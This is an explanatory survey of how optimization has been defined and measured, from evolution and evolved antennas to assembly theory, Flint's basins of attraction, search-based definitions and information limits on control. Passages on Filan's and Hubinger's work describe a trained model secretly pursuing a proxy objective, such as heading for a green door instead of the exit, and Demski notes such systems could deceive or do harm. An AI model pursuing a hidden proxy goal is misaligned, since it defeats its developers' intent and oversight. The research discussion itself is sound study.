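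In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) have since proved a more general bound. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes from what they would be without it. The most that can be gained per generation is proportional to population size times the variation in fitness. For each unit of this variation, very strong selection may gain only one bit, while weak selection can gain as many bits as there are individuals in the population. Hledík and colleagues think Kimura and Worden found stricter limits because their models left out chance. In one simulation, selection biased each of 1,000 genes by only about 0.09 bits, but together the genes held 88 bits of information about the trait under selection.

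Selection also has to maintain earlier gains, because copying errors constantly degrade them. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky argues that removing each new harmful mutation takes about one death, so most selection goes into maintenance. He concludes that total complexity probably stopped growing within a hundred million generations of the first multicellular organisms, and that evolution has since replaced old complexity with new. This conflicts with Kimura's estimate of steady growth since the Cambrian. However, the one-death rule describes strong selection, and Hledík and colleagues found that weak selection can maintain far more information for the same number of deaths.

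All of these are upper limits, and a population may stop far below them. Peck and Waxman discuss a model in which every position in the genome affects the value of every other. Starting from a random genome of 5 million positions, a population makes only about 17 improvements before any single change would make it less fit. Selection now opposes change at every position, so a common method of counting credits the genome with 2 bits per position, or 10 million bits, even though selection altered almost none of it. Ranked against all possible genomes, it would score only about 24 bits, because it has been selected over little more than its 15 million nearest neighbours. Evidence that selection now preserves a feature therefore does not show that selection built it.

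### An antenna and a circuit that nobody drew

Engineers have used the same method to make hardware. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes how two evolutionary programs designed antennas for the three small satellites of NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, launched on 22 March 2006. One program represented an antenna as a branching set of building instructions, and the other as a list of numbers. The programs started from random designs, simulated how each would perform, kept the best and varied them. According to SpaceNews, the first design took about ten hours.

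Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that the best antenna from each program outperformed the one the mission's contractor had designed by hand. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues identify the contractor's antenna as a quadrifilar helix, four wires wound round a common axis. When a change of orbit altered the requirements, the team adjusted the fitness function (the formula that scores each candidate) and had a new design in less than a month. The antenna that flew looks like an irregularly bent paper clip.

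If we rank antennas by performance, very few arrangements of wire do as well as the helix, and even fewer do as well as the evolved antenna. The evolved antenna therefore scores higher, although nobody planned its shape. Outcomes alone show that something steered the wire towards a good shape, but not whether it did so by foresight or by repeated trial and selection. In this case, people set the target and the search found the shape.

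Adrian Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) describes a circuit evolved on a chip whose cells and connections software can reconfigure. Thompson used 100 cells, set by 1,800 bits, and scored each configuration by how well the physical chip told a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, with no clock to time the signal. After several thousand generations, a circuit separated the tones reliably. He then held individual cells at a constant value to find out which ones mattered. Many did not, but a few did even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. The circuit also performed worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip.

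A human engineer would normally avoid such dependencies, because a design that relies on the quirks of one patch of silicon is of little use on another chip. But every candidate was tested on the same patch, so nothing penalised this reliance. The ATP experiment had a similar result. After further mutation and selection, its best protein bound ATP without any attached RNA, and bound other nucleotides at least a thousand times more weakly. But it stayed folded and soluble only when ATP was plentiful, because the experiment had selected for binding alone. Smith and colleagues corrected this by selecting mutants in the presence of a chemical that unfolds proteins. Changing two amino acids raised the temperature at which half of the protein unfolds from 57.5 to 79.5 °C.

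Living things show signs that the process that made them lacked foresight. In mammals, a nerve that controls the voice box runs from the brain down into the chest, loops round a large artery near the heart and goes back up the neck. In a giraffe, this detour is several metres long. The corresponding nerve in fish takes a fairly direct route to the gills. As necks grew longer, each small change stretched the existing path. An engineer could have moved the nerve to the other side of the artery, but selection could do so only if the steps in between were viable.

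Reuse of old parts is weaker evidence in a single product, because engineers also keep old parts, as they often do in software. But engineers can also copy a good part from an unrelated product, as the makers of cars and ships both did with radio. Animals almost never acquire parts from distantly related species. Feathers are good for flying, for example, but no bat has them. The way parts are shared across many species is therefore much better evidence of descent with modification than the quality of any one part.

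### Specified complexity

The mathematician William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, used similar arithmetic to infer a designer. In *The Design Inference* (1998) and *No Free Lunch* (2002), he argues that an outcome has "specified complexity" if it matches a pattern that one can state independently of the outcome and is too improbable to be due to chance. He sets the limit at a probability of 10⁻¹⁵⁰, or about 500 bits. This is one divided by the product of 10⁸⁰ particles in the universe, 10⁴⁵ possible changes per second and 10²⁵ seconds. The limit generously allows for the number of attempts, which one also has to allow for in the ATP experiment.

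Dembski gives the example of a county clerk in New Jersey whose supposedly random drawings gave the Democrats the top line of the ballot 40 times out of 41. The probability that fair drawings would favour them at least that often is 42/2⁴¹, or 35.6 bits. There were few drawings, so a limit much lower than 500 bits is enough. Suspicion seems reasonable partly because of this number, but also because clerks can have party loyalties and nobody has suggested an evolutionary process that would put Democrats at the top of ballots. Random proteins that bind ATP score about the same, and their score is no reason to suspect design.

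For living things, selection is another candidate explanation. Wesley Elsberry and Jeffrey Shallit (2011), in *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"*, object that rejecting chance doesn't favour design when selection could also have produced the result. The relevant likelihood ratio is then P(result | design) / P(result | selection), which is the same whether the result's improbability under chance is 50 bits or 5,000. The giraffe's nerve does affect the ratio, because selection would readily produce such a detour and a competent designer probably would not. At Kimura's rate, selection could accumulate 500 bits in about 1,700 generations, provided that a series of improvements leads to the result.

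Dembski can reply that he means to rule out every natural process, including selection, before he infers design, but then he has to estimate how probable the outcome is under selection. For his main biological example, the bacterial flagellum (a rotating tail), he instead calculated the probability of its proteins coming together at random. Elsberry and Shallit criticise him for sometimes calculating a probability from the way an event might actually have come about and sometimes treating all arrangements as equally likely. By the second method, even Toby's string of ten million ones is far beyond the 500-bit limit.

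He also argues that evolutionary programs succeed only because a programmer has put information into the fitness function. The NASA antenna gives this some support, since engineers specified what they wanted. But natural environments also favor some variants over others without anyone specifying a target. A drought, for example, kills the plants that need the most water. Counting the bits in the finished organism still doesn't explain why natural environments so often favor partial solutions.

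### A test that names no function

Calculating functional information requires naming a function and knowing how common it is among all possible configurations. Walker (2026), in *Metrology of Complexity*, argues that researchers studying the origin of life can do neither. By one estimate, a few common elements can form 10⁶⁰ different molecules of up to 30 atoms, and nobody can survey them all; a standard database lists about a thousand small molecules that living things use. If researchers choose functions known from present-day biology, they bias the search towards life as it happens to exist on Earth.

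Walker helped develop assembly theory, which Sharma and colleagues (2023) presented in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*. Its central measure is the assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from basic parts when anything already built can be reused. The word ABRACADABRA has eleven letters, so adding them one at a time takes ten steps. But one can build ABRA in three steps, extend it to ABRACAD in three more, and then attach a second copy of ABRA in a single step, so the word's assembly index is 7.

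For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds. The amino acid asparagine has an index of 7, tryptophan has 12, and ATP has 21. Chemists can estimate the index without first identifying the molecule, using mass spectrometry or, as *Open, Reproducible Calculation of Assembly Indices* (2025) notes, infrared and nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy.

A high index alone is not enough, because a random tangle of atoms may also take many steps to build. Assembly theory therefore counts copies as well. Sharma and colleagues combine the two in an equation:

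A = Σ e^(aᵢ) (nᵢ − 1) / N

Here aᵢ is the assembly index of the i-th kind of object, nᵢ is its number of copies, and N is the total number of objects. One more assembly step multiplies an object's contribution by about 2.7, while doubling a large number of copies only doubles it. An object with only one copy contributes nothing, because repetition is the evidence, as it was with the two drives to the airport.

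*The Physics of Causation* (2026) derives the exponential from the assumption that selection turns a continuum of possibilities into distinct objects. No one has measured the exponential. Someone who rejects the assumption has no reason to read A as an amount of selection, but can still use the index and the number of copies.

The experimental evidence mostly concerns the index, because a mass spectrometer detects only molecules that are already present in many copies. In 2021, Marshall and colleagues compared samples from living and non-living sources, and only those from living sources contained molecules with an index above about 15. *Assembly Spaces* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that a high index together with many copies "cannot arise abiotically". A limited set of samples can't establish that, only that no such molecules turned up in the lifeless samples tested. Assembly theory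 also still needs a baseline record of what chemistry produces without life.

Hector Zenil and colleagues have made the most detailed criticisms of assembly theory. In *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory and their classification of molecular biosignatures* (2024), they found that standard data-compression methods, applied to the same kind of data, separated living from non-living samples at least as well as the assembly index did. They argue elsewhere that the index is in effect a version of a well-known method that compresses text by reusing pieces that have already occurred, and that it therefore explains nothing about selection.

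Defenders of the theory have answered with examples of strings that the index and the compression methods rank differently. These examples show that the measures are not identical, but not that the index is better at detecting life. Walker adds that the ideal behind compression, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, is uncomputable and so can't be approximated in the way science requires. That claim is too strong, since any compression method gives an upper limit on that length, though with no guarantee of how close the limit is.

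The assembly index has a milder form of the same problem. Researchers conjectured that finding it is NP-complete, which would mean that no known method is fast in every case. *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (2026) rejects an earlier attempted proof because that proof allowed only a predefined set of joining steps, and addresses the general version for strings. *Assembly Spaces* recommends using algorithms from the study of formal grammars to bound the index quickly. These algorithms also compress data, so Zenil and colleagues seem to be right that the assembly index is closely related to data compression.

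Minerals pose a different challenge. *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions* (2024), whose first author, Robert Hazen, helped develop functional information, reports calculations in which some clusters of metal and oxygen atoms in minerals have indices as high as those of large biological molecules. Walker replies that mineral calculations often use a crystal's repeating unit, which nobody can observe as a separate object, and that measurements on real materials should settle the dispute. The threshold of 15 also came from organic chemistry in water, so it may not hold for minerals. But a test meant for other planets will have to deal with unfamiliar chemistry, and a threshold that must be found again for each kind of material is less general than the definition of the index.

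Even a reliable threshold would not identify the kind of process that made a molecule. Many synthetic drugs, like the complex molecules that plants make, have an assembly index above 15 and exist in enormous numbers of copies. In assembly theory, both count as products of selection because evolution also produced the chemists who made the drugs.

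## The view that optimization is steady movement towards a target despite disturbance

All the measures so far start from a finished result, such as a protein, an antenna or a car at the airport. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint proposed looking instead at the process, and at what happens when someone disturbs it. His first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of x = 1 and adjusts x to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when the guess is right. At each step the program calculates the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of it from x. The slope at 1 is −4, so the next guess is 1.004, and later guesses rise to 1.41421.

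If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the program still ends at 1.41421. Flint points out that this is unusual, since overwriting a variable that a program is using usually makes it crash or give a wrong answer.

Flint generalises from this case. An optimizing system tends to evolve towards a small set of configurations (the target) from anywhere in a larger set (the basin of attraction), and it continues to do so despite perturbations, or disturbances along the way. For the program, Flint puts every number the computer can store in the basin, but the code he prints has a smaller one. Guesses between 0.01 and 15 work, but a guess of −1 leads to −1.41421, and a guess of 100 leads to −3,899 and then to ever larger numbers. Flint does stress that every basin has an edge, and says a system pushed beyond it dies.

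### Houses, balls and trees

Flint next imagines a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint. The basin contains every arrangement of materials and healthy builders, and the target contains the arrangements in which the house matches the blueprint. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders replace it the next day. Scrambling the atoms so thoroughly that no builders are left would put the system outside its basin.

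A ball in a valley also counts as an optimizing system. It reaches the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone moves or pushes it, but not if someone turns it into a cube. Adding a robot that tries to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it. Flint considers the difference between the two systems a matter of degree.

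The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways. Changing one bit of the robot's memory might disable it, while hardly any microscopic change would keep a ball without a robot from rolling down. Another small change, such as reversing a sign in its code, might make the robot carry the ball to the highest point instead.

Flint's definition doesn't require dividing a system into an optimizer and a thing being optimized, though that division is natural for the robot and the ball. He shows this with a sealed region, 100 metres on each side, containing soil, air and one tree. The target is the set of arrangements in which the tree is fully grown, and the basin includes every stage from a seed onwards. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape but doesn't stop it growing, and a tree cut at the base may grow a new trunk. Natural selection explains how such trees came to exist, but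 it isn't what makes this one grow. DNA is a better candidate for the optimizer, but every cell has its own copy, and the DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell.

Daniel Filan asked whether a definition like Yudkowsky's would make a person's liver an optimizer of their income, since the person couldn't earn money without it. Flint thinks this is like asking whether the planet or the star is "doing the orbiting". The person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and the liver is a necessary part of it. This seems a good answer for the liver, but it gives up on asking which part of a system does the optimizing, a question that has a useful answer for the robot.

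Billiard balls bouncing around a table don't qualify as an optimizing system, since moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because it stays in any new orbit it is nudged into. But one reader pointed out that air resistance slowly brings satellites down. If the target is wreckage on the ground, a satellite in a low orbit is much like a ball in a valley, and the thrusters that keep it up are a disturbance. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends on the target the analyst has in mind, just as a score in bits depends on the ordering.

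### What Flint measures

Robustness depends on how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large they can be. A self-driving car can cope with being moved to another street but not with random changes to its computer's memory. Robustness is closely related to the breadth of the basin, because every disturbance the system recovers from leaves it in the basin. A reviewer of Flint's essay concluded that the phrase "despite perturbations" is redundant, and that Flint had redescribed what mathematicians call an attractor. This seems mathematically right, and Flint himself says the concepts are very close. In practice, though, disturbing a system is often the only way to find out how far its basin extends.

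A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target without making it any less of an optimizing system. The robot is highly retargetable and the plain ball is not. Flint places the tree in between, since giving it leaves of a different shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells. Another commenter noted that one can retarget a thermostat by turning the dial or by making its sensor read too low, which causes it to overheat the room.

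Flint also measures duality, the extent to which one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. The robot and ball have high duality, and the tree has almost none.

### Other starting points

A driver who chooses exits by rolling a die could happen to take the only route to the airport. This arrival would score 15.8 bits, the same as the friend's, because the score depends only on where the car ends up. But only the friend would reliably reach the airport if a street were closed or the trip started somewhere else. Flint's definition separates the two drivers because it depends on what would have happened in these other cases.

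A capped bottle of water shows the difference more clearly. If a one-litre bottle is in a room of 50 cubic metres, a molecule placed at random in the room has a one in 50,000 chance of being in the bottle, which is 15.6 bits. A litre of water contains about 3.3 × 10²⁵ molecules, so with random placement as the baseline and water in the bottle ranked highest, the score is about 5 × 10²⁶ bits. Yudkowsky would not have to say that the cap wants anything, because there is a simpler account of it, but that does not lower the score. The capped bottle is not an optimizing system on Flint's definition. The water starts inside and stays inside, so the basin is no larger than the target, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in.

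Flint's approach requires more of the observer. Someone who finds an antenna can estimate how few arrangements of wire would perform as well, but to apply Flint's test they would need to disturb the process that made it, or model that process well enough to predict the effect of a disturbance.

One reader's main objection was that the definition requires time. A program could find the minimum of a function in one go by working out a formula for the slope and solving for where it is zero. It would give the same answer as Flint's program without approaching it gradually, and it might not recover if someone corrupted the calculation halfway through. This is a weakness of the definition if "optimization" is meant to include every way of finding a minimum. It matters less if the aim is to describe things that keep pushing the world in one direction.

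### A state that rises in an ordering

A state is either in the target set or outside it, so a target set describes open-ended goals poorly. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no final speed to settle at, and Flint concedes that a person trying to make money has no end point either. Altair's *Draft* replaces the target set with an ordering of states. A system consists of a set of states and a rule that takes each state to the next, and its trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through. Optimization occurs when the state rises in the ordering along the trajectory.

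Altair measures the rise by subtracting the bits of the earlier state from those of the later one. With three coins ranked by the number of heads, going from one head to three gains 3 − 0.19 = 2.81 bits, and going back loses the same amount. A companion piece, *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, proposes also subtracting the average gain from other starting states over the same period, to exclude any rise that would have happened by default. Altair would like to reserve "optimization power" for bits gained per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics, whereas Yudkowsky uses it for the bits themselves.

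Altair treats robustness as a separate quantity, not as part of the definition of optimization. The die-roller's lucky trip therefore counts as optimization, because the car moved up the ordering. Gas spreading through a container also counts if more disordered states rank higher, an example from *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*. Flint considers a similar case, the universe drifting towards maximum disorder, and says it is either not optimization or extremely weak optimization, because nearly all possible configurations are already close to the target. Measuring the gas example in bits gives a similar result. If all exact arrangements of the gas are equally likely, a typical one scores only about one bit, however orderly the gas was at the start.

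The same essay objects that "rising" is ambiguous without a time horizon. Requiring every state to be at least as good as the one before would exclude anyone who accepts a loss now for a larger gain later. Altair replied that he never adds up the goodness of states along a trajectory, because the later states are what matter. That deals with the temporary loss, but the analyst still has to choose when to make the comparison.

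A ball in a valley counts as an optimizing system under both versions of the definition, which many people find hard to accept. *Defining optimization*, a page from Dovetail, the research group Altair now leads, accepts that attractors are optimizers and says that the more interesting optimizers are agents. The reviewer of Flint's essay thought that this leaves out an essential requirement, that an agent be able to steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that requirement, the reviewer argued, a list of dangerous optimizers would include bacteria and runaway global warming along with AI. Neither Flint nor Altair treats "optimizing system" as another name for "agent", and the reviewer's argument is a good reason not to.

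Dovetail also acknowledges on its page that no formal definition is generally accepted. More recently, researchers in its fellowship have tried to connect the behaviour with what is inside the system. *Seven ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* (2025) considers a theorem from control theory about regulators that contain a model of their environment. The theorem assumes that the system is already in a good state and stays there, so it doesn't cover the movement from bad states to good ones that Flint and Altair both regard as optimization.

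### Can a closed system move into a smaller set?

Flint describes an optimizing system as physically closed, but the possible exact states of a closed system cannot converge on a smaller set. At the finest level of description the laws of physics are reversible, so two different states can never turn into the same state. If the system could be in any of eight exact states now, there will still be eight possibilities at any later time. Total entropy also tends to rise, by the second law of thermodynamics. One reader gave the example of a mushroom growing in a sealed box of soil, air and spores. The atoms can be arranged in far more ways once the mushroom has grown than before, so the system has moved into a larger set of states.

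Flint had anticipated a weaker objection, that every closed system eventually decays into a uniform gas. He suggested either assuming an outside source of power or applying the definition only up to some time limit. The time limit doesn't resolve the stronger objection, because reversibility holds over any length of time. An outside power source resolves it if the system can also get rid of waste heat, but then the system is no longer closed.

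*Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, by Dovetail contributor Daniel C, gives the most thorough answer. Besides releasing waste heat, an agent can lower the entropy of one part of the world by storing information in its memory or by using information it already has.

A coin shows how the last two work. Suppose it is equally likely to show heads or tails, and an agent with a blank memory looks at it, records what it sees, and turns it to heads if necessary. The coin's entropy falls from one bit to zero, but the memory's entropy rises from zero to one bit because it now records how the coin started. If the agent already had that record, the coin and the memory together started with only one bit of entropy, because each was a copy of the other. Turning the coin to heads removes the coin's copy and leaves the total at one bit, so entropy doesn't have to increase elsewhere.

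The objection therefore defeats Flint's definition if the configurations are exact states of a closed system, but not his other formulation, in which "some part of the universe" moves towards the target. The analyst then has to decide which part matters, such as the mushroom rather than the warm air around it. Flint wanted to avoid dividing the optimizer from what it optimizes. Choosing a part is a different division, but the physics doesn't determine it either.

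### What "smaller" means

The target must be smaller than the basin, but counting configurations doesn't always show which is smaller. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* uses the square root as an example. Any interval around √2, however short, contains as many numbers as the whole set of positive numbers, in the sense that we can pair them off with none left over. The essay proposes comparing probabilities instead. This also helps when the sets are finite, because we would expect a system to move from a large but improbable set to a small but probable one anyway.

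If the first guess is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, the chance that it is already within 0.005 of √2 is one in a thousand, so a program that always gets that close narrows the possibilities by about 10 bits. If the first guess is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2 instead, the program narrows them by 6.6 bits. Measuring the narrowing therefore requires a baseline, even though Flint's definition seemed to do without one.

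Another reader's example shows that the choice of configuration space matters too. Suppose we add ten irrelevant on-off switches to the description of a system, and the system resets them all to zero at every step. The basin becomes 1,024 times larger while the target stays the same size, so the measured optimization power rises by 10 bits. Using probabilities doesn't prevent this, so we need an independent reason to leave the switches out.

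### A test on a grid

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar made Flint's ideas more precise in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). Conway's Game of Life is an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The entropy objection doesn't arise here because the rules are not reversible. For example, a board with one live cell and a board with two live cells far apart both become empty at the next step.

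Both an agent and its surroundings are patterns of cells in this world. To find out how an agent would fare in a given context, Krakovna and Kumar paste its pattern into that context and run the rules. A pattern p is robust for a property P within a set of contexts C if, for every context in C, the board eventually has property P after p is pasted in. The basin of attraction is the largest such set C. A disturbance is part of the context, such as a glider (a small pattern that travels diagonally) on course to hit the agent some steps later.

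Krakovna and Kumar match several patterns to Flint's cases. Like the bottle cap, a block (four live cells in a square) stays as it is until something hits it. Like the satellite, a glider doesn't return to its old path after something deflects it. An eater corresponds to the ball in the valley. It can destroy gliders arriving from a certain direction and survive, so boards with different numbers of incoming gliders all end with the eater alone. Krakovna and Kumar first thought that an empty board would also qualify, because stray cells on it die out. They withdrew this when they saw that the same reasoning would make any finite pattern qualify.

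To measure robustness on a finer scale, Altair proposes flipping one cell at a time in a glider gun, which emits gliders indefinitely, and counting the gliders after 1,000 steps. He had not run the experiment, but he expected most flips either to make no difference or to ruin the gun almost completely. The cells whose flipping ruins the gun would show where the optimizer is, if it is in any one place.

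Krakovna and Kumar call a pattern retargetable if a small change makes it robust for a different property in the same contexts. For example, rotating a glider gun makes it fire into a different quarter of the board. This change is small if measured by the length of its description, but not if measured by the number of cells that change. They did not settle on how to measure the size of a change or a set of contexts, so their definitions can't yet rank patterns by how strongly they optimize.

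They also suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict. One can retarget a computer built from Life patterns by changing its input, but then any context that changes the input will also divert the computer from its original target. But whether the two conflict depends on which disturbances one includes. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C when someone opens a window, and having a dial that changes the target temperature does not make it less robust to open windows.

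## The view that the internal mechanism matters

A score in bits depends on a system's results, and Flint's test depends on how the system responds to disturbance, so neither requires examining its internal mechanism. Filan (2018), in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, argued that a good definition of optimization should refer to that mechanism. Suppose a programmer trains a neural network to control something, keeping whichever version earns the most reward. Filan worried that the network might, unknown to the programmer, choose its actions by optimizing some other quantity that has so far risen and fallen with the reward. He wanted a way to discover this from the code, because one would like to avoid running such a program.

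He objected to definitions that count a system as optimizing a quantity whenever that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. The lid of a water bottle meets such a definition, since the water would evaporate or spill without it. But the lid is only a rigid object that some optimizer designed to keep water in.

Filan accepts that Yudkowsky's preference for simpler accounts excludes the lid, but he is uneasy about this reason. He thinks an optimizer should still count as one when we have its source code and can predict its every step. A reader took the opposite view, that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who don't know how a thing works. The reader's example was bubbles in boiling water, which seem to be born, grow, divide and die until one learns the physics. Filan replied that he understands some optimization algorithms well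 enough to build them, and they still seem to him to optimize. He seems right, since a chess program still searches for good moves after somebody has read its code.

The test also misses some real optimizers, as Filan later noticed in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Frankfurt-style cases are thought experiments about moral responsibility in which a person chooses to do something they would have ended up doing anyway. Similarly, if a thermostat has a backup that would hold the room at the same temperature, removing the main thermostat makes no difference, so it doesn't count as an optimizer under this test.

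### Two buttons

A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* described a case in which the score seems wrong even for something that is clearly an agent. A person can press either of two buttons, which are equally easy to press. One brings about the best possible world by that person's standards, and the other produces a taco. Suppose that one possible outcome in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is as good as that world, and one in eight is at least as good as a taco. Pressing the first button then scores 1,000 bits, and pressing the second scores 3.

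A different baseline removes nearly all of this gap. If we compare the person with someone who presses a button at random, the perfect world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0. The other 999 bits are due to the machinery behind the button. This is a good answer, but it requires knowing which actions were open to the person, and we could not learn that from the perfect world alone.

### Search as the defining feature

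*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) uses the bottle cap to motivate a definition based on internal mechanism. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The cap doesn't search for anything, so it is not an optimizer, although its designers optimized it.

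Such a definition may help predict what a system will do in new situations. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger discussed how the goals of a trained model could differ from the goals its makers used to select it. Suppose we train two programs on mazes in which the exit always has a green door. One program memorises a list of turns for each maze, while the other plans a route to the nearest green door. Both always get out, so their results are the same. In a new maze, where the exit is brown and the green door belongs to a cupboard, the memoriser gets lost and the planner goes straight to the cupboard. The planner can still navigate competently, but it heads for the green door instead of the exit we intended it to find.

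Anyone who knew that the second program searched for green doors could have predicted its failure without a test. Someone who prefers to measure outcomes could reply that testing the programs in more mazes would also have revealed the difference, but that would have required the testers to think of putting a green door somewhere other than the exit.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) argues that Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only one of two things that people call optimization. In selection, a process tries many options, gets feedback on each and ends up with a good one, as search algorithms and natural selection do. In control, a system acts in the world as events unfold and gets only one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile uses sensor feedback to adjust its course, but it flies a single path.

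This affects how we count bits. A search algorithm has a definite set of options, so we can compare its choice with a random member of that set. To score the missile, we have to decide what else it could have done and what an unguided missile would have done.

A chess program involves both selection and control. It searches through possible moves, then plays one that it can't take back. If there are 32 legal moves and the program plays the one it rates highest, it scores 5 bits as a selector. If its ratings are bad, it can score about 5 bits on every move and still lose the game. Demski compares this to the difference between a map and the territory, because the program searches a model of the game but its success depends on the game itself.

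Many effective controllers, such as thermostats, don't search. Demski describes plants as very complex thermostats, which achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings without apparently storing a target anywhere. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is going but still calculate its course from a formula, without comparing alternatives. The search-based definition excludes thermostats, plants and such missiles, along with the bottle cap. Demski suspects that systems become agent-like at some point before they start to search. He suggests someone might invent a measure of "control power" that is very low for bottle caps and high for thermostats. Flint's definition already separates bottle caps from thermostats.

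Demski doesn't claim to distinguish precisely between selection and control. He considers defining selection as optimization in which only the final result matters, and control as optimization in which every step matters. But natural selection, one of his main examples of selection, looks more like control by this definition. He also considers whether the two may be ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system.

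### In defence of effects

The search-based definition is hard to apply, because a trained neural network consists of a great many numbers and nothing in it is labelled as an option or an objective. In a later reflection on his essay, Filan wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had developed a definition that would let people tell from a controller's mechanism whether it was an optimizer. People who agree that the mechanism matters may therefore still have to rely on behaviour.

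Natural selection is also an awkward case. It selects among variants, but it has no model of the world and doesn't store a formula for fitness. If we take the requirement of an explicit objective literally, natural selection is not an optimizer, even though it produced every living thing. We could relax the requirement, but then it would be less clear what the definition excludes.

Demski points out that a learned system could push powerfully towards a bad outcome without any internal search. He thinks such a system would be less likely to deceive people as part of an explicit plan, which is a good reason to care about the mechanism. But it could still do severe harm, and a safety test that checked only for search would miss it. It seems best to use outcomes to decide whether a system is steering events, and to use the mechanism, when it can be identified, to predict what the system will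 do next.

### How much a controller must observe

If good results were possible only with a certain kind of mechanism, the dispute would matter less. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a result of this type in 2000. As Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put it, feedback control is "essentially a zero sum game", in which each bit that a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one additional bit of the system's entropy. In symbols,

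ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; C)

Here ΔH is the entropy the controller removes, and ΔH_blind is the most any controller could remove without observing the system. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state X and the controller's action C, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and a controller can either leave it alone or turn it over. A controller that doesn't look can't reduce the uncertainty, because turning the coin over only swaps the two probabilities. ΔH_blind is therefore 0. A controller that looks, and turns the coin over only if it shows tails, always ends with heads. It removes one bit of uncertainty, which is the most the limit allows for one bit of observation.

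Touchette and Lloyd also consider a faulty sensor in a longer 2004 paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. If the sensor gives the wrong answer 11 per cent of the time, the coin ends up heads 89 per cent of the time, which leaves half a bit of uncertainty. The controller has removed half a bit, the same amount of information that its sensor provided.

The proof treats a controller that can see as a collection of blind ones. When it takes a particular action, such as turning the coin, it does the same as a blind controller that always takes that action, except that it starts from a narrower range of states. It therefore can't reduce the entropy of that range by more than ΔH_blind. Averaging over the actions gives the theorem, because the average narrowing equals the mutual information.

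A blind controller can remove the whole bit if it has an action that sets the coin to heads whichever side was up before. Success then no longer shows that anything observed the coin. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* compares ear plugs, which reduce all sound without any information about it, with noise-cancelling headphones, which have to measure the incoming sound to produce the opposite wave.

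The bottle cap resembles the ear plugs, but it doesn't even reduce entropy, because the water was already in the bottle. Getting the molecules into the bottle would be different. According to a related theorem in *Do-Divergence*, a demon that sorts n gas molecules from two connected containers into one of them needs at least n bits of mutual information.

Even when the theorem implies that a controller has information, it may greatly understate how much. *Proof Explained* gives the example of a computer that picks a random string of five bits. A player enters a string, and the computer outputs 00000 if the two match and the string it picked if they don't. A player who can see the first four bits, and always guesses that the fifth is 1, reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. A blind player can remove at most 1 bit, so the theorem implies that this player has at least 1.17 bits of information,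 although the player is using 4.

Most agents also want something other than low entropy. *Goal-directed optimisation requires information*, written for Dovetail's 2026 fellowship, imagines an agent that must go out with an umbrella if it is raining and without one if it is dry. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and the agent gets it right 99 per cent of the time. It must know something about the weather, since a blind agent would be right only half the time. But a blind agent could make the outcome perfectly predictable by always staying at home, even though it would fail at the task, so the theorem doesn't show that the successful agent has any information. The essay replaces entropy with distance from a goal and proves a similar inequality with a correction term. If the agent always gets it right, the new result implies that it has at least one bit of information, which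 is exactly the amount needed to know whether it is raining.

### What a password can unlock

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem might suggest that one bit of observation allows at most one bit of optimization. John Wentworth conjectured something like this in *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock*, but he measured optimization differently. Suppose a system is given a random goal. Wentworth measures the most information about that goal that an observer could get from the outcome alone. In the coin example, a system that can't look at the coin produces heads and tails equally often whatever its goal, so the outcome carries no information about the goal. A system that can look produces whichever side its goal specifies, so the outcome carries one bit.

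Wentworth then found a counterexample to his own conjecture, building on suggestions by a commenter, Yair Halberstadt. In it, an action consists of a guess at a random 50-bit password and a message of a million bits. If the guess is right, the outcome is the message; otherwise it is 0. A system that doesn't know the password guesses right about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so it gets about a billionth of a bit through on average. If the system has seen the password, it gets all million bits through, so observing 50 bits adds almost a million bits of optimization.

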